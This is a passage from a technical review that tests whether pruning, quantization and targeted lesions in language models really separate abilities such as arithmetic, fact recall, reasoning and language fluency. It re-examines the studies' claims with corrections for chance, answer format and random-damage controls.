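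Li and colleagues (2024) stored weights in 3 bits and found that scores fell more on GSM8K than on MMLU. The corrected losses are still larger on GSM8K, but the gap is small at two of the three model sizes. The last column gives the losses as rates, calculated with Wang and Bagci's formula.

| Model size | Loss on GSM8K | Loss on MMLU | GSM8K's rate of failure relative to MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
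| 7B | 42% | 38% | 1.1 |
| 13B | 34% | 17% | 2.2 |
| 70B | 14% | 10% | 1.4 |

The model had to write its answers to GSM8K, while on MMLU it only compared the probabilities of four options. Compression typically degrades short written answers about 1.5 times as fast as multiple-choice answers, so the format could explain the gap between the two benchmarks at 7B and 70B. The gap at 13B is larger than 1.5 times, although the format effect in Wen and colleagues' data was about 4.5 times.

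Any remaining gap can't simply be attributed to the written reasoning. Wang and Bagci cite two studies that compared reasoning with direct answers on the same questions, though neither involved compression. Written reasoning was more robust than direct answers under simulated hardware faults. After training on low-quality text, it lost more than direct answers in Llama-3-8B (38% against 26%) but less in Qwen2.5-7B (7% against 20%).

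Marchisio and colleagues (2024) reported that mathematics degrades most when multilingual models are quantized. Wang and Bagci report that the gap vanished after correction in three of five settings, but they don't give the underlying losses, so it is hard to say how large the gap is in the other two.

Better evidence supports the claim that layer pruning harms written answers more than multiple-choice answers. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each shortened model on answers that the full model had written. A LLaMA model kept nearly 90% of its score on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on tests that require a written answer, such as GSM8K and programming.

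These percentages are raw scores divided by intact scores, so guessing inflates the multiple-choice figure. Wang and Bagci found that correcting for guessing cut the gap between the two kinds of test from 27–40 points to 6–25 points across the models.

The fine-tuning also affects the size of the gap. When Shrestha and colleagues trained the pruned LLaMA on a public dataset, its retained score on the multiple-choice tests was 25.9 points lower than when the full model had written the training answers. On a different dataset, switching to the full model's answers raised the retained score on the written tests by 31.2 points. The retained scores therefore depend on how well each ability responded to the retraining as well as how much pruning harmed it.

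Shrestha and colleagues addressed the objection about format with a test that requires no long answer. They asked for the answer to sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and scored only the first token, restricted to the digits 0 to 9. Pruning lowered average accuracy to 29%, and a failure to write long solutions can't explain that drop. By Wang and Bagci's calculation, the pruned models lost 70% of their margin above chance on this test before fine-tuning and 34% after it. They lost 24 to 41% on the multiple-choice tests, so the arithmetic loss after fine-tuning was within the same range.

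The arithmetic loss also explains less of the GSM8K loss than it first appears. Shrestha and colleagues tested Minitron, a public model made by removing half of Llama-3.1-8B's layers and retraining the rest on about 94 billion tokens. It scored 13% on the sums, close to guessing, compared with 58% for the original, and further fine-tuning did not restore the ability. It still solved 23.9% of the GSM8K problems, about half the original's score. A model can do one operation at a time in a written solution, but the sums require two before it writes anything.

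The single-layer results come closest to a double dissociation. In Qwen and Llama, removing certain layers sharply lowered scores on mathematics and code but left the text fluent. In Mistral, removing layer 24 made the model ramble after a valid answer without lowering its scores. But these results come from different models, and a double dissociation requires both lesions in the same model.

### Two rankings that hold

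Gromov and colleagues (2025) removed a fifth of a model's layers, and its GSM8K score fell from 50.0% to 10.6%. Its MMLU score stayed about the same, even when the model had to write out its reasoning before answering. GSM8K therefore suffers more than MMLU even when both tests use the same response format, and guessing can't explain the difference.

The two tasks may still differ in difficulty. If a word problem takes eight steps and one wrong step makes the answer wrong, damage that makes each step fail 18% of the time is enough to reduce GSM8K to 21% of its intact score, because 0.82 to the eighth power is about 0.2. An MMLU question may require only a single fact, and a model that reasons incorrectly can still pick the option it would have picked without reasoning. Scoring each step of the solutions separately would show how much of the gap comes from their length.

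Gromov's ranking could also be a real effect of losing the deeper layers. In Wang and Bagci's experiments, removing a run of late layers produced the order of failure that differed most from the order under random damage. To test this explanation, researchers would have to remove randomly chosen layers from Gromov's model until the overall loss matched the loss from removing the deeper layers. If GSM8K still collapsed while MMLU held, the ranking would be weak evidence about what the deeper layers do.

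The other ranking that holds comes from a study of quantized reasoning models by Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), who found that harder mathematics problems fail before easier ones in the same format. The comparison varies difficulty by design within one ability, so it shows how easily a dissociation can arise without any difference between abilities. The study's multiple-choice test was damaged most in three of five settings, so written answers don't always fail first.

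### Fact recall and in-context learning

Wang and Bagci's audit does not cover the 2023 claim by Jin and colleagues that fact recall deteriorates before in-context learning, so that claim needs its own check. (The audit does include a 2024 quantization study by a different Jin.) In their main experiments, Jin and colleagues used SparseGPT to prune two OPT and two LLaMA models of 13 to 33 billion parameters. The table shows how much they could remove before the models' average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its baseline.

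| Task | Score from guessing | Share of weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA), no supporting text | about 0 | 30% |
| Web questions (WebQuestions), no supporting text | about 0 | 40% |
| Trivia questions with a supporting passage | about 0 | 50% |
| Search-engine questions with a supporting passage | about 0 | 60% |
| Questions with an invented answer in the prompt | about 0 | 70% |
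| Learning a linear rule from examples, two classes | 50% | 60% |
| Learning a small neural network's rule, two classes | 50% | 60% |
| Learning a decision tree from examples, four classes | 25% | 70% |

In the last three tasks, the prompt contains 32 examples, each with four whole numbers and a class label, and the model must label a new case. The 5% rule is lenient here because guessing is often correct. If the intact model scores 70% on a two-class task, the rule allows a fall to 66.5%, which is a loss of 17.5% of the margin above chance. On a free-answer question, where guessing is rarely correct, the rule allows a loss of only about 5% of that margin.

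Wang and Bagci's formula would allow a two-class task with that baseline nearly four times as much damage as an equally fragile free-answer task. How many extra weights can be pruned as a result depends on how fast damage builds up as pruning continues, so the bias may explain some or all of the difference between 30% and 60%.

The same problem weakens the control for difficulty mentioned earlier, in which Jin and colleagues made the linear task harder until the intact models could barely learn it. A harder task brings the intact score closer to chance, which is 50%. If the intact model scores 52%, a pruned model that has completely lost the ability still scores 50%, which is within 5% of the intact score. The control can rule out difficulty only if the scores are corrected for chance.

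Comparing questions with and without a supporting passage is fairer, because the model writes its answer in both cases and guessing earns almost nothing. The tolerated pruning still rises from 30–40% without the passage to 50–60% with it. This difference survives the checks on chance and format, but the tasks are not equally difficult. The right answer probably has a much larger margin when the model copies a name from a passage than when it recalls the name. The questions also differ, because the trivia set with passages contains only the 881 of 7,993 questions whose passages fitted into the models' input. A better design would ask the same questions with and without the passage, keep those the unpruned model gets right both ways, and compare the pairs with similar margins.

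Jin and colleagues found the same order when they compared OPT models of different sizes, each trained separately. Going from 30 to 13 billion parameters lowered accuracy by more than 5% on questions without a passage, while on questions with a passage the model could be as small as 6.7 billion parameters without a loss that large. They conclude that the difference is a general effect of size, which may well be true, but a single shared resource would produce the same result, since a smaller model presumably has less of it.

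They also came close to a two-lesion test by pruning the attention and feed-forward parts of LLaMA-13B separately. Removing 60% of the feed-forward weights lowered trivia accuracy by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights. The two did about equal harm on the linear task, so the result isn't a crossover. The feed-forward pruning also removed about twice as many weights, because the feed-forward parts of this model are about twice as large.

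Later results suggest that "fact recall" is too broad a label. *UniComp* found that factual recall was the most robust of the abilities it tested. Wang and Bagci's results on capitals and rare answers show that some facts survive compression much better than others. Jin and colleagues suggest that the number of parameters needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of facts, whereas learning from the prompt may need only a small, general-purpose set of weights. Even if they are right, both abilities could use the same weights.

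### Whether reasoning or question answering fails first

Recent studies disagree about whether compression harms reasoning most or least. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* fitted its formula to ten models and found that reasoning declines slowest as pruning increases, with an exponent of 0.22. Question answering declines fastest, with an exponent of 2.42. The paper recommends removing 60 to 70% of a model for reasoning-heavy uses and less than 40% for question answering. Shrestha and colleagues and *UniComp* found that reasoning declines most.

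Much of the disagreement comes from how the two studies label their tests. *Pruning Laws* measures "reasoning" with PIQA, WinoGrande, HellaSwag and two versions of the ARC science exam, all multiple choice. Shrestha and colleagues call the same five tests classification and measure "reasoning" with GSM8K and programming, where the model writes its answer. The only question-answering test in the main *Pruning Laws* experiments, CoQA, also requires a written answer. In both studies, performance on the five multiple-choice tests holds up under more compression than performance on the written ones.

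Guessing explains part of the gap between reasoning and question answering. Two of the five reasoning tests have two options and three have about four, so guessing earns roughly 35% on average. LLaMA-7B scored 64% on them before pruning. With half the model removed, the fitted formula predicts that reasoning keeps 82% of its score and question answering keeps 27%. Correcting for chance lowers the reasoning figure to about 59%. Question answering then degrades about 2.5 times as fast as reasoning, and a change of answer format can produce a difference that large.

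The exponent measures how steeply performance eventually collapses, but it is a poor guide to which task fails first because the formula also includes a constant. In the pooled fit, the two curves cross when about 17% of the model is gone, and question answering is ahead before that point, though the paper warns that the formula overstates performance at very light pruning. In the fit for GPT-OSS-20B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, CoQA has an exponent of 3.53 and a constant of 38.86, which would put the pruned model above its intact score until about 65% of its layers were gone. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, has an exponent of 0.52 and a constant of 0.54. CoQA is far more fragile by the exponents, but the constants imply that CommonsenseQA loses nearly half its score almost immediately.

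*Pruning Laws* explains the collapse on CoQA by suggesting that the circuits for retrieving knowledge have little redundancy. But CoQA consists of conversations about a passage that supports the answers, and by Jin and colleagues' account, such questions should be relatively robust. Jin and colleagues also included a worked example in their prompt that showed how to format the answer, and *Pruning Laws* did not. Some of the pruned models' failures on CoQA may therefore be formatting errors. Rescoring the outputs for content would show whether they are.

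The gap in *UniComp* is harder to dismiss. The pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B described earlier kept about 84% of its knowledge score and 40% of its reasoning score. If the knowledge tests had four options and the unpruned model scored 65% on them, correcting for chance would lower the 84% only to 74%. The remaining gap could come from differences in test format or difficulty, and Wang and Bagci complain that studies of this kind vary the damage, the tasks and the scoring at once.

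*UniComp* reports a more promising result. Pruned models performed substantially better when the sample text used to decide which weights matter included reasoning. Changing this text changes which weights are removed but not how many, so the comparison could become a crossover test. If reasoning text preserved reasoning better and ordinary text preserved knowledge better, a single resource could not explain both results. If reasoning text preserved both better, it may simply have led to less damage overall.

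*Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (Hossain, Shafin and Al Mumin, 2026) concludes that reasoning and common sense are far more fragile under quantization than reading comprehension. This conclusion depends almost entirely on GPT-OSS-20B, and it shows how a floor effect can produce a ranking of abilities.

| Bangla test | Score from guessing | Intact | Quantized | Share of the margin above chance kept |
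|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 36.9% | 23.3% | none |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 44.0% | 18.8% | none |
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 58.4% | 26.8% | 5% |
| PIQA | 50% | 64.1% | 49.7% | none |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 50% | 53.9% | 50.9% | 23% |

The quantized model was close to guessing on every test. Performance on BoolQ appears robust because the intact model scored only 3.9 points above chance, so its score could fall very little before reaching chance. The comparison may not isolate quantization, because the quantized version's name, gpt-oss-20b-ShiningValiant3-W8A16, suggests that someone had also fine-tuned it.

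Hossain and colleagues' figures for LLaMA and Qwen don't support their claim that the pattern holds in all three model families. The quantized LLaMA lost 0.8% of its BoolQ score, 0.4% on CommonsenseQA and nothing on OpenBookQA. The quantized Qwen lost nothing on BoolQ and improved slightly on three of the other four tests.

In other studies, quantization lowers accuracy too little to show which abilities are more fragile. Oladri, Priya and Wu (2026), in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, found that accuracy on four reasoning tests never fell by more than 3.1 points in any of five models. At 4 bits, LLaMA-3.2-3B lost 1.6 points on GSM8K and 2.4 on LogiQA, a four-option logic test. Each test had 500 questions, so the standard error of each score is about 2 points, and neither loss is clearly different from zero. After correction for chance, the losses are about 2% and 14%, but with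 this much sampling error the gap is not good evidence of a difference in fragility.

The same model did seem to make different kinds of mistakes. Skipped steps rose from 44% to 78% of its failures, while chains that failed because of one early error fell from 15.8% to nearly none. This would be more informative than a small change in accuracy if the labels were reliable. Oladri and colleagues had a language model assign them, and a second model that labelled a sample agreed on none of the 36 cases of early error.

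Mild compression does leave a pattern, but detecting it takes many tasks. In models that kept at least 85% of their ability, Wang and Bagci could still partly predict the order of losses from random damage, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.65.

### The claims side by side

None of the studies in the table compares its ranking with the one random damage produces at the same overall loss, so every claim still needs that check.

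| Claim | How it fares on the other checks | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization fails before yes/no questions (Men and colleagues) | Reverses in the 13B models after chance correction | An order that depends on the model |
| GSM8K fails before MMLU at 3 bits (Li and colleagues) | Gap is small at 7B and 70B; formats differ | A twofold difference at 13B, possibly due to format |
| Mathematics fails first in multilingual models (Marchisio and colleagues) | Vanishes in three of five settings | A gap of unknown size in two settings |
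| Written answers fail before choices (Shrestha and colleagues) | Gap roughly halves after chance correction; retraining complicates it | A gap of 6 to 25 points, and a real loss of arithmetic |
| GSM8K fails while MMLU holds (Gromov and colleagues) | Passes on chance and format; difficulty unmatched | The best candidate for a test against random layer removal |
| Harder mathematics fails first (Liu, Sun and colleagues) | Passes on format; differs in difficulty by design | Evidence that difficulty affects the order |
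| Fact recall fails before in-context learning (Jin and colleagues) | Learning tasks fail on chance; questions with and without a passage pass on chance and format but differ in difficulty | Answers in the prompt outlast answers from memory |
| Question answering fails before reasoning (*Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*) | Fails on chance and format; order depends on dose | Multiple-choice tests outlast one written test |
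| Reasoning fails before knowledge (*UniComp*) | Chance alone is unlikely to explain it; format and difficulty remain open | A large gap, and a possible crossover between sample texts |
| Reasoning fails before reading comprehension in Bangla (Hossain and colleagues) | Fails because of a floor effect | No evidence about the order |

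## Which targeted ablations survive the checks

In a targeted ablation, researchers choose which components to remove, usually based on a theory of what those components do. The theory predicts which abilities the model should lose, and researchers can remove other components for comparison. If they do, the ablation should give better evidence than compression that the abilities are separable.

### Removing the directions that few texts use

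Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, tried to remove memorized text from OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They reported the work in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*.

Merullo and colleagues' method relies on the curvature of the loss. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and its curvature along a direction in the weights measures how sharply it bends as the weights move that way. A memorized passage tends to have some direction of very high curvature, because a small change there makes the model stop reproducing the passage, but this direction differs from passage to passage. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one text in 10,000 and 0 for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for every text. Averaged over all the texts,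 the first has a curvature of 0.01 and the second has a curvature of 1. Merullo and colleagues therefore expected directions with low average curvature to be used for memorized text.

The edit has four steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model. At each feed-forward weight matrix *W*, record the signals that enter it and the gradients on its output side, which show how a change in the output would affect the loss.
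2. Find the main axes of variation in the signals, *v*ⱼ, and in the gradients, *u*ᵢ, and the strength of each axis, *μ*ⱼ and *λ*ᵢ.
3. Write the matrix as a sum of pieces, one for each pair of axes: *W* = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ. The product *λ*ᵢ*μ*ⱼ estimates the average curvature along each piece.
4. Keep the pieces with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

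Merullo and colleagues did this to two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of a 32-layer model. They chose the layers and the 60% threshold by how well the edit suppressed memorized passages while preserving general performance. The benchmark results below are therefore less open to selection effects than results from a lesion found by searching for a dissociation.

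| Kind of task | Share of baseline kept | Example, intact and edited |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions, 76.4% and 81.2% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% | Trivia with a Wikipedia page, 76.0% and 72.0% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% | Trivia without the page, 78.0% and 64.8% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K, 67.5% and 44.7% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% | Passages from the training data, 99.9% and 3.4% |

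Merullo and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and fact recall rely heavily on specialized directions in the weights, and that logical reasoning relies on widely shared ones.

### Floors and long answers

The scoring exaggerates the contrast at both ends of this table. The model counts as reciting a training passage only if it reproduces 48 tokens exactly, so a 7% chance of error at each token would lower the success rate to 3%. The test also includes only passages that the intact model recites, so almost any damage would lower the score.

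Length doesn't explain the whole loss, though. The edited model completed only 16.1% of a set of historical quotations, which required eight tokens each, so its error rate must have been about 20% per token. Recitation may simply be easy to disrupt, since a different edit that didn't use curvature suppressed memorized text nearly as well. That edit removed the parts of layer 21's matrices that contribute least to their overall size, and the model could then recite only 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations.

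The intact model scored near chance on some reasoning tasks in the table. One set of questions in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, asks which object each person holds after a series of swaps. The intact model scored 34.8% with three objects, 20.4% with five and 15.2% with seven, while guessing would score 33%, 20% and 14%. The edited model scored about the same, but this is not evidence that the edit spared the ability to track the swaps, because the intact model showed little sign of having it.

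Other reasoning results are more convincing. On questions about who is lying, where chance is 50%, the score rose from 82.4% to 82.8%. On ordering three objects from a list of clues, where chance is 33%, it rose from 56.4% to 60.8%.

### Mathematics and computer science

The best-matched comparison comes from MMLU-Pro, because all its subjects use the same multiple-choice format. The intact model scored between 23% and 27% on four of them. The table also includes BalancedSubnet, another method for removing memorized text. It trains a mask that switches off individual feed-forward weights so that the model gets worse at memorized passages but stays good at other text. The two edits raised perplexity by similar amounts, from 19.0 to 22.8 for the curvature edit and to 23.6 for BalancedSubnet. The shares of the margin above chance assume that guessing scores 10%.

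| Subject | Intact | Curvature edit | Margin kept | BalancedSubnet | Margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.4% | 15.8% | 44% | 22.6% | 94% |
| Physics | 23.6% | 19.9% | 73% | 22.4% | 91% |
| Business | 26.1% | 20.4% | 65% | 21.8% | 73% |
| Computer science | 26.1% | 26.3% | 101% | 25.1% | 94% |

The gap between mathematics and computer science remains after matching on baseline accuracy, and correcting for chance widens it. If guessing scored 14%, the highest estimate for MMLU-Pro, mathematics would keep only 20% of its margin above chance.

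Sampling error is a bigger concern. MMLU-Pro has 1,351 mathematics questions but only 410 in computer science, where the improvement amounts to one question. If the scores before and after the edit are treated as independent, the 7.8-point difference between the two subjects' changes has a standard error of 3.4 points. A paired comparison would probably reduce this error. But mathematics had the largest loss of the 14 subjects and computer science was one of only two that improved, so choosing this pair after seeing the results makes the gap look larger.

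Two sets of questions can have equal accuracy but different margins between the right answer and the wrong ones. The margin may be smaller in mathematics, where questions often require several calculations. Merullo and colleagues did not match questions on margin, but they did compare the written solutions, which offer some evidence about what went wrong. In one GSM8K problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same solution as the intact model, line by line, until it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260, so the error was in the addition rather than the reasoning. They note that other solutions changed more. Counting calculation and reasoning errors over the whole benchmark would therefore be more useful than this example.

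### What a random removal would show

Merullo and colleagues report no control that removes random pieces. Removing an equal number at random would be a poor control, because the edit removes pieces that matter little to most texts, while a random selection would include pieces that matter to nearly all of them and would probably do far more harm. A better control would remove random pieces from the same matrices, matched to the edit on overall loss as described earlier.

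Such a control would probably cause some of the same losses. Wang and Bagci found that longer sums failed sooner under random noise, random zeroing and compression. Random damage also tends to remove rare facts first, and the edited model lost them first too. It was almost as good as before at naming a country's largest city, but its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to baseline. Accuracy at counting objects, a task close to arithmetic, fell from 62.4% to 39.6% under the curvature edit and to 45.6% under BalancedSubnet.

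The best evidence that the edit has a specific effect comes from the intact model. Merullo and colleagues measured how strongly the signals from each task act on the pieces with high and low curvature. Memorized text acted on the low-curvature pieces about 1.6 times as strongly as questions from OpenBookQA, a science test. Simple arithmetic resembled memorized text, and its score fell heavily after the edit, while the science score hardly fell. The measurements, made before any damage, therefore predict the order of the losses. But a task that uses low-curvature pieces heavily could also be fragile under every kind of damage. Repeating the measurement for randomly selected pieces would show whether it predicts the harm from removing the pieces measured or only general fragility.

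### A reversal between two edits

Comparing the curvature edit with BalancedSubnet on the same task reveals a crossover in the benchmark scores that Merullo and colleagues did not test.

| Task | Intact | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet | Better after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% | BalancedSubnet, by 15.6 points |
| GSM8K | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% | BalancedSubnet, by 16.3 points |
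| Trivia without a page | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% | BalancedSubnet, by 11.8 points |
| Trivia with a page | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% | Curvature edit, by 1.2 points |
| Adjective order | 77.2% | 72.8% | 58.8% | Curvature edit, by 14.0 points |
| Plausibility of sentences about sport | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% | Curvature edit, by 16.8 points |

The reversal between multistep arithmetic and the questions about sport is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. The scores are multiples of 0.4 points, which implies 250 questions per task. With that many questions, each lead is more than four times its standard error, which is large even for a pair picked from 27 tasks. Neither method used these questions to choose its weights.

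The reversal is still weak evidence that arithmetic and judgements about sport have separate mechanisms. Nobody predicted it, and each edit has only one version. If repeated versions varied as much as Wang and Bagci's random runs, a lead of 16 points would be unremarkable. The edits are also different in kind, since one removes directions that run through a whole matrix and the other switches off single weights.

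BalancedSubnet may damage the model in a way that has nothing to do with sport. On memorized prompts, and sometimes on ordinary ones, it made the model write the word "measure" repeatedly. It also lowered the score on sorting a list of words from 13.6% to 0.4%, while the curvature edit left that score unchanged. If the same kind of derailment caused the losses on adjective order and sport, the crossover separates arithmetic from the ability to keep writing coherently. Rescoring the outputs, with nonsense counted separately from wrong answers, would show whether it did.

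The trivia results are closer to the question most researchers care about, which is whether recalling a fact differs from finding it in the prompt. The curvature edit harmed recall more than reading, and BalancedSubnet did the reverse, so they form a double dissociation. But the model was only 1.2 points better at reading after the curvature edit, so the results at best suggest a crossover.

### The same edit in an image classifier

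Merullo and colleagues also tested the edit in a case where they knew what the network had memorized. They trained a vision transformer, a network that classifies images, on ImageNet photographs after giving 10% of them random labels, which a network can learn only by memorizing them.

| Measure | Intact | Curvature edit | Edit by size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs given their memorized wrong label | 81.6% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
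| Same photographs given their true label | 10.5% | 66.5% | 58.9% |
| New photographs classified correctly | 67.0% | 71.7% | 67.8% |

The recovery of the true labels is not independent of the loss of the memorized ones, because a photograph can't receive both. Accuracy on new photographs is independent, and it rose by 4.7 points while the memorized labels almost disappeared. A single resource that helps both tasks can't produce these two changes, so the memorized labels must have interfered with general classification. The curvature edit also did better on new photographs than the edit by size. The two edits left equally few memorized labels, but both were near the floor on that measure, so this comparison is less informative.

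The result is good evidence that memorizing random labels and classifying new images depend partly on different directions in the weights. It applies only loosely to language models, because a random label conflicts with everything else the network has learned about the image, whereas remembering a quotation usually doesn't prevent a model from reasoning.

### Lesions that resemble aphasia

Several studies in 2026 tested whether damage to a language model produces symptoms like those of aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury. Roll and colleagues zeroed parts of seven kinds of weight matrix in five models with about a billion parameters each. They gave each damaged model 20 prompts and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check the answers for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning, invented words and repetition. This produced 112,426 scored answers.

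They also compared large targeted lesions in Gemma-3-1B with random lesions that zeroed the same number of weights. The targeted lesions removed every weight of one kind from the first 13 of the model's 26 layers.

| Weights removed | Number | Average answer length, in words | Share of distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27.4 | 47% |
| All attention keys | 3.8 million | 2.9 | 16% |
| Random weights | 3.8 million | 27.3 | 48% |
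| All feed-forward gates | 103.5 million | 1.0 | 5% |
| Random weights | 103.5 million | 36.3 | 50% |

The large contrast doesn't show that the lesions were selective. An attention head selects which earlier words to use by comparing a query with each word's key. When every key is zero, all the comparisons come out the same, so the head can't favour one word over another. Zeroing the keys in half the layers wrecks the model. A three-word answer scores near the floor on almost any task, so it can't be used to show that one ability suffered and another survived. The random lesion to 3.8 million weights, about 0.4% of the model, left it nearly intact, so it gives no pattern to compare.

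The problem is clearer in the symptom scores. In one scoring, 80% of answers showed at least one symptom after the keys were removed, compared with 83% after the matched random lesion. Roll and colleagues acknowledge that the symptom list describes collapsed output poorly, since some answers were only punctuation.

Their main comparison, between lesions to attention and lesions to the feed-forward parts, also uses milder damage. Feed-forward lesions more often produced vague, formulaic and off-topic answers. The difference remained when they matched lesions on total symptoms, as described earlier, and when they matched them by how far the damage shifted the model's next-word predictions.

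Two further checks make the result look modest. A crossover would require attention lesions to produce some symptoms more often, but feed-forward lesions produced more of all eight symptoms that Roll and colleagues list as having the largest differences. Those eight account for nearly all of the 3.73-percentage-point distance between the two profiles, so no other symptom can differ by as much as a percentage point in either direction. The profiles are therefore consistent with feed-forward lesions doing slightly more harm, mostly to whatever fails most easily in these models.

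The other check is how much the results vary between random draws of the weights to remove. In one test, the average distance between the profiles for attention keys and for feed-forward matrices was 0.173. Two draws from the same kind of matrix differed by 0.135, so random variation could account for most of the apparent difference between components.

### Components that matter for one story

If a group of components supports a language ability, removing it should impair that ability on any suitable prompt. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* tested this. The search for attention heads described earlier used a classifier trained on transcripts of people with and without aphasia and on samples of machine gibberish. It classified the lesioned model's retellings of *Cinderella* or explanations of how to make a sandwich. People with Broca's aphasia speak in effortful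 fragments, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense.

The search succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts across 11 models, but the lesions did general damage on other prompts. The lesioned models answered a median of 4 of 15 short questions correctly, compared with 8.5 for the intact models. The Broca and Wernicke lesions produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers to prompts outside the search.

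This is expected from a search that fits a single answer. The effect also depended on the exact combination of heads. For 83% of the heads in a typical lesion, restoring that head alone removed the aphasia label, and most of the resulting answers were gibberish. The two types also did not have clearly different locations. The Broca and Wernicke lesions in the same model shared a median of 54% of the smaller lesion's heads, three times the number expected by chance. Across single heads, the effects on the two types had a rank correlation of 0.93.

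The same researchers had more success with steering, which removes nothing from the model. They averaged the model's internal activity while it read transcripts from patients with one type of aphasia, subtracted the average for healthy speakers, and added the difference to its activity while it wrote. Two experts labelled the answers to prompts that had not been used to choose the settings. The table counts an answer if either expert gave it the label.

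| Steered towards | Answers | Labelled Broca-like | Labelled Wernicke-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broca's aphasia | 76 | 44 (58%) | 9 (12%) |
| Wernicke's aphasia | 77 | 13 (17%) | 44 (57%) |

These results form a crossover on fresh prompts, with differences of 41 and 45 points. Each difference would be about six standard errors if the answers were independent, but answers from the same seven models probably are not.

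Even so, the result doesn't show two separate abilities. The columns record styles of failure, and each expert gave an answer only one label, so a Broca-like answer usually can't be Wernicke-like as well. A single scale running from broken fragments to fluent nonsense would produce the same table. The directions fit this explanation. After the researchers subtracted what all the aphasic transcripts had in common, the remaining Broca and Wernicke directions were partly opposed, with median cosines between −0.65 and −0.41, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. A better test would score grammar and meaning separately, so that an answer could be rated as impaired in both, either or neither.

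### Languages in one model, and errors in naming pictures

*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* compares weights that matter to several languages with weights that matter mainly to one. The researchers fine-tuned six models on each language and ranked the weights by size times gradient. They then zeroed either the top 1% of the shared weights or the top 1% of those specific to English, Chinese or French.

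The shared lesion also caused a collapse, raising the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in Qwen's vocabulary would score about 150,000. The lesioned model did worse because it strongly favored wrong tokens. This shows that the weights are essential to the model, but not that they hold a general language ability, since the lesioned model would presumably fail at any task.

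The language-specific lesions were milder and more interesting. The researchers used each model's internal activity to predict existing brain recordings of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language. They report that lesioning the weights for one language mainly weakened predictions for its native speakers.

The design could support a crossover, because the three lesions and three groups of listeners give a three-by-three table. Its brain maps, however, compare each lesioned model with the intact one. For a crossover, the model with the English lesion would have to predict English speakers' brain activity worse than the model with the French lesion does, and the reverse would have to hold for French speakers. Predicting brain activity also differs from using a language. Measuring each lesioned model's perplexity on new text in all three languages would be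 a simpler test.

Picture naming offers a different kind of dissociation, predicted from what a model lacks. The patient comparison mentioned earlier, *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026), added noise to LLaVA, a model that handles both images and text, and compared its errors with those of 88 people with aphasia. Because LLaVA has no stage that assembles the sounds of a word, the researchers predicted that it would match patients on errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", but not on errors such as "mat" for "cat" or on invented words unrelated to the target.

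For six of the eight categories of response, the pictures that gave patients trouble also tended to give the damaged model trouble, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.50. As Yang and colleagues predicted, the correlations were lower for the other two categories, at 0.11 and 0.08. But unreliable scores also lower correlations, and the rates will be noisy for any kind of error that patients seldom make on a given picture. The correlations need correcting for the reliability of each category, in both the patients and the model. Even then, the result would describe a difference between people and models, and would not show that two abilities within the model are separable.

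### How the targeted claims fare

| Claim | How it fares on the checks | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues: memorized text fails first | Passages require 48 exact tokens, and the test includes only those the intact model recites | A heavy loss even on eight-token quotations, which another edit also produces |
| Merullo and colleagues: mathematics fails while logic and computer science hold | Passes on chance, format and baseline; some logic tasks start at chance; margins unmatched and no random control | The strongest single dissociation in this table, and a good candidate for a random control |
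| Merullo and colleagues: closed-book questions fail before open-book ones | Passes on baseline and written format; rare facts fail first, as under random damage | A loss of 13 points against 4 |
| Curvature edit and BalancedSubnet have opposite effects on arithmetic and sport | Large differences on both tasks; unpredicted, one version of each edit, and possible nonsense output | A crossover worth repeating |
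| Merullo and colleagues: an image classifier loses memorized labels and improves on new images | Scores move in opposite directions, which a single helpful resource can't explain | Good evidence of interference between the two |
| Roll and colleagues: attention and feed-forward lesions cause different symptoms | Passes on overall damage; barely exceeds the variation between random draws; no clear reversal | A small difference in profile |
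| *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*: head lesions cause types of aphasia | Fails on fresh prompts; the lesions share many heads | General damage to language |
| *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*: steering causes types of aphasia | Crosses over on fresh prompts; the labels largely exclude each other | Two styles of failure, possibly ends of one scale |
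| *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*: languages share a core and have weights of their own | The core lesion is a collapse; the brain maps compare lesions with the intact model | A three-by-three design that could test for a crossover |
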